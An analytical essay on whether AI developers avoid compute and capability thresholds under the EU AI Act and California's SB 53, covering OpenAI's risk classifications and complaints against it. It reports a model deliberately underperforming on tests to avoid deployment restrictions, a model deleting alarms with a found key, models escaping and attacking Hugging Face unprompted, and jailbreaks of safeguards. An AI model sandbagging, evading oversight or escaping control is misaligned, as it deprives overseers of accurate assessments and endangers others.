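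Nvidia lost the money without breaking the rule or being fined, because it had built a chip for one particular limit and the government changed the terms. A developer that stops at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP takes a similar risk in Europe, because the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold. The developer has less to lose, since designation would only require it to carry out the duties, while Nvidia lost its largest customers for the chip.

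The rule then changed again for political reasons. In the summer of 2025 the administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, while Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, for a 25% share. A January 2026 rule introduced case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the H200 is well under both limits. By then the department was counting memory speed, which had made the H20 attractive.

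Nvidia had much stronger reasons to design around a limit than a developer at 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. Its sales to China were worth billions of dollars a year, while the developer would save perhaps €5 million. But Nvidia had to design, test and manufacture new products, and the developer only has to stop training a little earlier. Both can measure accurately in advance where they stand relative to the limit.

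The two cases differ most in what outsiders can check. Nvidia publishes its specifications, and anyone who buys a chip can test it, so claiming a false score would have been foolish. Selling a restricted chip without a licence can also bring a prison sentence, or a civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale. Nvidia chose to redesign its chips under those conditions. A developer whose compute count is secret can either shrink its training run or report a false number, and we can infer little from Nvidia's behaviour about how often such a developer would misreport.

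### Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, in an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to hire their own auditors. In the other group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

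Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the share was 59% in the independent measurements. The cluster below the limit was mainly the result of misreporting, as it seems to have been among French firms.

Auditors in the second group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs most. The law and its penalties were the same for both groups. The plants with independent auditors presumably expected the regulator to learn their true emissions, which made the existing penalties more credible.

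The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the random assignment, the fixed fee or the repeated measurements. It does show that better measurement can change behaviour without a larger fine. The earlier guess was that a developer that deliberately goes 5% over the compute threshold has a 4.5% chance of being fined. An honest outside check of every large training run would raise that chance considerably.

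Several of the bills in Congress would require large AI developers to hire an outside body to assess them. If the developer can choose and pay that body, the developer has the same power over it that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. A licensed body could lose its licence for bad work, but only if someone checks the work. Checking a compute total is fairly easy, because a second auditor can recalculate it from the same logs months later. Checking was harder in Gujarat, where engineers had to go back to the chimney while the plant was running.

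## Looking for models built to stay under the compute line

The earlier calculations predict a cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP and few between 10^25 and about 2.25 × 10^25. Published compute figures show no such gap, but they are too few and too imprecise to rule out that some developers avoid the threshold. Most companies with the largest models publish no figures.

### Models from before the European duties

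In mid-2025, just before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. It gave a compute figure for 25 of them:

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1–2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2–4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4–8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8–16 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Over 16 × 10^25 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 models used less than 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of those used no more than 1.2 × 10^25. So there was no gap just above the threshold before the duties applied.

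It is harder to tell whether models were already clustered just below the threshold. Epoch found another 22 models that it believed were under 10^25, but it couldn't confidently rule out that they were over. A model that a developer had deliberately stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 would look like any other uncertain case.

When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its test scores. It tried this method on models with known compute and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24 at 2.0 × 10^25. Both models were under the threshold, but the estimates put them over it. Errors of a factor of two would spread the estimates for a cluster of models at 9.5 × 10^24 from about 5 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25. Even the estimates that Epoch labels "Confident" in its main database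 are only accurate to within a factor of three.

With so few models, individual judgements also matter. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch instead listed it at 1.0 × 10^25 because it assumed the model used at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. One of the six models just above the threshold may therefore belong 16% below it.

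The estimates near the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP are no firmer. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, based on test scores. However, Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) assumes that pre-training GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million, while training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the two companies paid similar prices for compute, GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10^26, which is twice the threshold instead of two-thirds of it.

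### Models released in 2026

Companies that let others download their models often publish the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, which are enough to calculate training compute. The table shows the training compute of some of the largest models of 2026 for which both numbers are public, calculated at six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Developer | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Distance from 10^25 |
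|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 34% below |
| Apertus 1.5 | ETH Zurich and EPFL | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 29% below |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 28% below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 6% below |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | 1% above |
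| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.11 × 10^25 | 11% above |

DeepSeek probably didn't choose the amount of training data for V4-Pro to keep it under the 10^25 threshold, although V4-Pro is where we would expect to find a model built that way. DeepSeek used the same 32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash, a much smaller model. V4-Pro may also be over the threshold, because the table leaves out later stages of training. For an earlier model, V3.2, DeepSeek reported that these stages used more than 10% as much compute as the first stage. The same share would put V4-Pro at about 1.03 × 10^25.

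LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, is so close to the threshold that rounding could put it on either side. If the figure of 48 billion parameters was rounded up from 47.5 billion, the model's estimated training compute is just under 10^25 FLOP. An outsider can't tell whether Meituan tried to stay under the threshold and succeeded, tried and failed, or never considered it.

Inkling, a model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, seems to have narrowly crossed the 10^25 line, which is evidence against the prediction that developers near the line will stay under it. Training on 40.6 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion would have kept the model below the line and hardly changed its quality. An open model that crosses also loses its exemption from most of the European documentation duties. The company may already do most of the required testing, or it may not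 have considered the threshold when it planned the run.

The table has no models above 1.2 × 10^25 because of gaps in what companies publish. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 are probably over the threshold, but their token counts aren't public. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would have crossed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Qwen3.8 uses 95 billion and would have crossed it after about 18 trillion. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 on 36 trillion.

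### How many models the thresholds should capture

To detect bunching, we need to know how many models to expect if nobody reacts to the threshold. The most useful forecast is in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They first project that the total compute available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They then assume that developers will spend 40% of that compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

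They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model gets between 5% and 50% of the year's total. The rest follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models in each tenfold size range together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the range below. Repeating the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions gives these totals, with 90% ranges in brackets:

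| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges for 2020–2023 contained every actual count, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The result for the end of 2024 is more encouraging. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch had found 24, although they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

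Separately, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. The estimate falls to about 10 if investment stalls and the largest runs are concentrated at one or two companies, and rises to about 80 in a boom. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions once, while a regulator might count some of them separately. Kumar and Manning also warn that their totals differ from the number of models the AI Act covers, because some models are never sold in Europe and some companies take on duties by modifying other companies' models.

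There is no complete public count for late 2026, so these forecasts can only be checked roughly. The five best-known American developers released more than 30 named models between August 2025 and November 2026, not counting small ones. If half of these came from new training runs above 10^25, adding them to Epoch's 33 gives about 50, and if all of them did, about 65. Chinese and smaller developers would add some more. The forecast for 10^25 therefore looks about right or slightly high.

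The forecast for 10^26 can't be checked this way. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. The compute used to train the largest language models had been growing about fivefold a year, which would imply a run of around 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026. Either growth has slowed or developers have stopped disclosing how much compute they use. Developers trying to stay under the American threshold can't explain a slowdown at that level, because Grok 4 was already five times over it and exceeding it by more adds no duties.

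These forecasts are too uncertain to reveal avoidance. The total would still be within the forecast range if a third of the 77 models expected above 10^25 were missing. By the median forecasts, 2026 should add only about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about five would be below 2.25 × 10^25 and fewer than one would be within 10% of the threshold. With exact figures for every model, we might notice if all five were missing, but not if only two were, because chance alone often makes that much difference.

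### Why developers use less training compute

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a little over five months earlier. It attributes the drop to OpenAI finding a cheaper way to improve its models. Pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then improves its answers, partly through reinforcement learning. New methods for training models to reason made post-training so effective that developers could cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training matches the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

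OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, so a delay would have hurt OpenAI. Epoch is inferring this from outside the company, but its account fits the timing better than the idea that OpenAI was avoiding regulation. California's SB 53 wasn't yet law when GPT-5 appeared in August 2025. OpenAI already had models above the European threshold, so making one model smaller wouldn't have freed it from the European duties.

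Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also found that final training runs made up less than half of research computing at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Since the European count leaves out failed experiments, a company can spend much more on research without moving closer to the threshold.

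Developers had other reasons to train smaller models before the European duties applied. Erdil wrote in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (December 2024) that leading models had about a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4. Smaller models are cheaper to serve to customers. Chip supply also constrains the largest training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a run of 10^27 FLOP would tie up most companies' chips for months and force them to connect several data centres, which is less efficient. Chinese developers also face American export limits.

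Ordinary progress can also let developers match a model's performance while staying below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that better methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls at the same rate, a developer 8% over the threshold could get the same performance from a model below it after less than a month of progress.

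How close a model comes to the compute threshold gives some evidence of why its developer stayed below it. A developer that wants to save money could stop anywhere below the threshold, while one that wants to avoid the duties should use most of the compute it can without crossing. Z.ai trained GLM-4 with about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2024 and GLM-5.3 with about 7.2 × 10^24 in 2026. It could have trained GLM-5.3 on more than 11 trillion additional tokens before reaching 10^25, so cost or a shortage of chips is a more likely reason for the lower figure than avoiding the duties.

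### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, so Epoch doubts such growth can last much more than a year.

The European Commission, California and New York all count reinforcement learning compute, so a developer can't reduce its total by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. The shift toward post-training makes a developer near the threshold more likely to cross it. A model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training stays below 10^25 if post-training adds 1%, but crosses if it adds 10%.

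However, even when every operation is counted, models at the threshold become more capable as training methods improve. In Epoch's illustration, the new methods give the same performance with about a ninth of the training compute, so a model trained with them using 9 × 10^24 operations may be as capable as an older one trained using 8 × 10^25.

Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, and none of these laws counts that computation towards the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have escaped SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The final version of the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would probably have caught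 the full o1, which Epoch lists as above that level. There is no sign that OpenAI built these models to escape regulation, and their much better performance at mathematics and programming is enough to explain why it built them.

The same essay describes how a developer could hide a large run by splitting it among several data centres. Each cloud company would see only part of the run, so a rule requiring cloud companies to report large customers could miss it. The developer would still have to add the parts together, so its legal total would stay the same. The essay also points out that nearly every developer wants this technique for ordinary reasons, such as finding enough electricity, so using it is weak evidence of intent.

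### Companies near a line

Most of the companies known to be near 10^25 offer downloadable models, such as Meituan, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab. France's Mistral may be another company near that line. Its Mistral Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters and would have crossed the line after training on 13 trillion tokens, but Mistral hasn't said how many it used.

Companies that modify other developers' models could also approach the threshold. The programming tool company Cursor built Composer 2.5 by adding reinforcement learning to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cognition started from a later Kimi model for its SWE-1.7. As companies use more reinforcement learning, more of these modifiers could pass the one-third mark at which the Commission treats them as providers.

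Companies near the American revenue line of $500 million are even harder to identify. Most startups don't publish accounts, and the line matters only to those that also train above 10^26 operations. MiniMax and Z.ai, which published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, had revenues far below it. A successful AI company also passes the line quickly. If its revenue triples every year, it goes from $450 million to $550 million in just over two months. No developer is known to have held back sales to stay under the line, and the states' rules are so new that few companies have had a reason to try. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make in carrying out its law.

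### Signs of intent

A memo or public statement showing that a developer chose a model's size to escape the duties would be much better evidence than any compute estimate, but none has come to light. No developer appears to have publicly contested its classification under the AI Act either, though one could have done so in private correspondence with the Commission.

The Swiss universities behind Apertus designed the model with the AI Act in mind. According to IDM's *Swiss Open Source AI Targets Compliance*, they took account of the act's transparency duties and used only publicly available training data. The first version used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which kept it in the category with lighter duties. But the developers advertised their compliance, and even version 1.5 used 29% less compute than the threshold. They could have trained it on almost 7 trillion more tokens without crossing the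 line.

Meta has withheld models from Europe, but the compute threshold doesn't explain which ones. In July 2024 it said it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models there because European regulation was too unpredictable. The largest of them, with 90 billion parameters, probably used less compute than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That same month, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in Europe, a text model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold had been its main concern, Meta should have withheld the text model and released the multimodal ones. Its dispute with European regulators at the time was mostly about training on personal data.

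Lobbying gives indirect evidence of what companies expect. Appenzeller and Perault, writing for a firm that invests in AI startups, want lawmakers to replace compute thresholds with revenue thresholds. They suggest that even a Texas proposal to regulate only companies with over $100 billion in revenue would separate large developers from small ones. That threshold would exempt OpenAI and Anthropic along with the startups. Investors would have little reason to fight a compute threshold if their companies could stay below it for about €31,000 a model. Their lobbying against it suggests they expect these companies to want much larger models.

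Most developers far above the European threshold have accepted at least some of the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025. xAI, whose Grok-3 is at about 46 times the threshold, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the act.

This is unsurprising for the largest companies, because they would lose far more by shrinking their models than by complying. Mistral's signature is more informative. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10^25. By the earlier calculation, a developer of either model would do better to stay below the threshold if the duties cost €5 million. Mistral may expect them to cost less, or it may think that European customers will pay more for a model whose developer has signed the code.

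## Judging capability thresholds that developers test themselves

A capability threshold can be much easier to avoid than a compute threshold, because the developer usually sets the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results. If a lenient test puts the model below the threshold, the developer saves the whole cost of the safeguards without giving up any performance.

### From a definition to a classification

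OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and a Critical model as one that could open new routes. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

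In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI can't try this on real targets, so it uses substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three tests it used for a programming model released in February 2026:

- Capture-the-flag puzzles ask the model to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text.
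- CVE-Bench asks it to exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code.
- Cyber Range asks it to plan and carry out attacks with several steps in 15 simulated networks.

OpenAI considers classifying a model as High capability only if it passes all three tests, but it doesn't treat passing as proof that the model has reached that level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

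The developer also decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's ability. In its Cyber Range evaluation, OpenAI gives the model 16 attempts at each network and counts one success as a pass. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts would pass 56% of the time under this rule, compared with 5% if it had one attempt and 92% if it had 50. The tools, instructions and time limits the developer chooses also affect whether the model passes.

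Outside testers can get quite different results from developers. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up. The model succeeded in 86% of simulated network attacks. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI hadn't classed as High, succeeded in 100% and did at least as well as the newer model in Irregular's two other categories. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may explain part of the gap.

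The model being tested can distort the results. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

Developers that run their own tests also decide what counts as a success. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms to finish the task. It then found a key in a system log, used it to delete the alarms and completed the attack. OpenAI treated this as a flaw in the test, closed the route and recorded a failure when the model couldn't find another. The model's final score was 12 passes out of 15. Arguably it should have been 13, because real networks also have keys left exposed.

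OpenAI judges the safeguards as well as the model. In 1,375 hours, hired testers found six universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such prompts are hard to find and that it also monitors accounts for misuse.

### A score near the line

OpenAI has published an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, one of its biology tests, which contains 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. It gave the test to 12 experts with doctorates and set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%.

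The table shows how often a model would reach the threshold on a random set of 156 questions, assuming it could answer a given share of all possible questions of this kind.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring 36.4% or more |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 33% | 20% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 43% | 96% |

The test misclassifies a model three or four percentage points from the threshold about one time in five or six. The real error is probably larger, because the questions come in groups of three about the same procedure, and a model that understands the procedure may get all three right. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on roughly the third- and fourth-best scores among 12 experts, and a different 12 could easily change it.

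Ten times as many questions would cut both errors in the middle rows to well under 1%, but experts have to write and check each question. Even a perfectly precise score would measure only how well the model answers questions, and a person who gets good answers may still fail in the laboratory.

A developer that wants a low classification can test the 40% model on two separate sets of questions and keep the lower score, which raises the chance of a result below the line from 17% to about 31%. Requiring a model to pass several tests before it is classified as dangerous has a similar effect. If each of three independent tests missed a dangerous model 17% of the time, at least one would miss it 43% of the time, though false alarms would become very rare. The results of real tests are correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but OpenAI's rule for High still makes missed crossings more likely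 and false alarms less likely.

The decision about GPT-5.3-Codex may have depended on a score difference that chance could explain. OpenAI had kept its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because that model lacked consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to measure. The older model scored 87% on that test and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three successes in 102 attempts. If the two models were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly 30% of the time.

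The Cyber Range results are better evidence of progress. The two models' results differed on six scenarios, of which GPT-5.3-Codex passed five and GPT-5.2-Codex passed one. If the models were equally good, there would still be about an 11% chance of a split at least this favourable to the newer one.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached its High capability threshold, but treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. This is a reasonable way to handle an ambiguous result when missing a dangerous model is worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, but it means the classification doesn't establish what the model can do.

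### What the law punishes

California's SB 53 doesn't define capability thresholds. Large frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for not following them. According to Ziosi, the reasoning is that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that lawmakers who act too early could lock in ineffective rules.

The framework must explain how the developer assesses its risk thresholds, applies safeguards and takes account of national and international standards, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The developer must also review the framework every year. But none of these requirements sets a maximum for the thresholds or a minimum standard for the tests.

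A developer takes a greater legal risk by tying its safeguards to a precise test score than by tying them to its own overall judgement. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 36.4% on a named test, and another promises them for any model that, in its overall judgement, would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Each developer's model scores 38%, and neither developer adds the safeguards. The attorney general needs only the score to prove that the first developer broke its promise, but has to show that the second didn't honestly apply its own standard. If, for illustration, the chance of a $1 million penalty is 50% for the first developer and 5% for the second, their expected penalties are $500,000 and $50,000.

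Critics called OpenAI's policy too loose before SB 53 took effect. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the policy demands, encourages or merely allows, and reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The online essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also argues that the policy isn't much of a commitment, and adds that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

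Some vagueness in the thresholds is justified. Tests go out of date quickly, and OpenAI has repeatedly added scenarios to Cyber Range as its models improved. A fixed pass mark would also let a developer do nothing about a model that scored slightly below the mark but alarmed everyone who used it. Discretion lets a developer excuse a dangerous model, but it also allowed OpenAI to apply the High safeguards without proof that a model had reached that level.

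### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under SB 53. The document's Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks closely follow the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical, but OpenAI attaches different promises to them.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The legal framework doesn't include that promise, but says OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds further protections. The legal framework also bases the classification on "a holistic judgment" and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

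OpenAI could therefore break its promise to halt development without clearly departing from its SB 53 framework. The attorney general might respond by citing the legal document's statement that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". He might also argue that OpenAI had made a false statement about its precautions, which SB 53 prohibits separately. Either argument would be harder to win than one based on a pause promised in the legal framework itself.

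A developer has less control over its classification in Europe, where the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of the developer's own test results. The duties come from the AI Act, so following a lenient framework isn't a complete defence. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves as its public summary for the EU's code of practice, so a vague sentence in it could protect the company better under California law than under EU law.

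The Commission has limited power near a capability threshold. Most leading models are already in the systemic-risk category because of their training compute, and designating a model doesn't determine whether OpenAI should classify it as Tier 2 or Tier 3. To challenge a tier, the Commission would have to show that the developer's evaluation or safeguards fell short of the act's requirements, and its own tests would be prone to the same errors as the developer's.

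### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused it of violating SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the group accepted the model's High classification but said OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards that classification required. Those safeguards were meant to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging research while OpenAI used it internally.

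OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI concedes that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify the intended meaning in later versions.

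Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked the autonomy in question, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

The system card gives some support to that second argument. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and the judgement of its own experts. It also writes that the Cyber Range results suggest improved long-horizon autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how much human guidance the model had during that time, so the observation doesn't prove autonomy, but it makes a confident denial of autonomy harder to accept.

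If the framework did require full safeguards, OpenAI probably didn't have them. It was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

A court would have to settle what the framework meant before it could find a violation, so OpenAI's own unclear drafting gives it a real defence. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The office has announced no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the lawsuit reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) concerns the attack on Hugging Face.

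In September, the Midas Project made a different complaint. It accused OpenAI of failing to publish the risk tiers of GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting. OpenAI again denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate category for loss of control.

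This complaint looks weaker on the missing tier numbers, because OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise in its Frontier Governance Framework to publish a tier for every model. It promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to document the results of its assessments. The complaint is stronger on loss of control, which the framework lists as a risk that OpenAI assesses. Without a published result, an outsider can't tell which safeguards the framework calls for.

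### When a model may already be Critical

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provided evidence about OpenAI's models that didn't come from a test score. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several specialists thought the models involved had reached the Critical threshold. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models used a previously unknown flaw to escape, and no human directed the attack.

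Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading of the policy made the models Critical but saw room for dispute. Under one part of the definition, a model qualifies if it develops working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The flaws used in July might not have been severe enough. A model also qualifies if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The July attack seems closer to this, but whether it qualifies depends on how new the strategy was and how well defended Hugging Face was, and the definition includes no measure for either.

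OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the classification and said it was reviewing the incident. Johnston also pointed out that models able to operate independently for days seemed to have the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. That makes it much harder for OpenAI to claim the same exemption for the July models, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in February, since the July models were newer.

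In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It declared the model Critical in September and released it first to a limited group of businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The release doesn't by itself break the promise to halt development, because the policy allows a Critical model to go ahead once its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI judges both whether a model is Critical and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

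Anthropic's classifications raise the same difficulty. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model past CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not past CB-2, which covers novel ones. Such a classification can be accurate, since designing a new weapon is much harder than copying an old one. But the ability to design a new weapon is also much harder to test, because testers can't compare the model's design with a known answer or safely build it.

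### Caution, cost and competition

Fear of penalties can't explain the earliest of these precautionary classifications. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological risks in July 2025, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The EU's duties for such models began the following month, and California's governor didn't sign SB 53 until September. OpenAI was probably being cautious, perhaps partly because of its reputation and the laws it expected.

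SB 53 was in force by February 2026, but its maximum penalty was small for a company of OpenAI's size. The law may even discourage cautious classifications. If OpenAI had not said the model might be High, The Midas Project could not have accused it of skipping the High safeguards. If OpenAI had dismissed three extra successes on CVE-Bench as noise, fewer of its commitments would have applied, and an outsider would have struggled to prove the decision wrong.

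Caution over GPT-5.3-Codex was also a fairly small burden for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sends suspicious requests to a less capable model and expects this to affect only a very small share of traffic. On a deliberately difficult set of user prompts, only 37% of those OpenAI's main monitor flagged belonged to the risky categories. Still, most customers could keep using the new model for ordinary programming.

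OpenAI accepted these safeguards against misuse by customers but disputed the ones for its own internal use. This could be because OpenAI takes precautions when they are easy and reads its policy narrowly when they are harder. It could also be because, as OpenAI says, it never meant the internal safeguards to apply to a model without long-range autonomy. A dated draft or an internal message from before the release could show which explanation is right.

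Competition gives developers reasons to give a model either a low or a high classification. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) describes AI programming as one of the industry's most closely watched races, and OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex had put it ahead. A developer that holds back a leading model can lose sales. But a high classification can also help a developer market a model as powerful, and OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical while claiming that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. A company well past a threshold may also want stricter rules for everyone, since large developers can spread the cost over more customers. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and an expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the reason.

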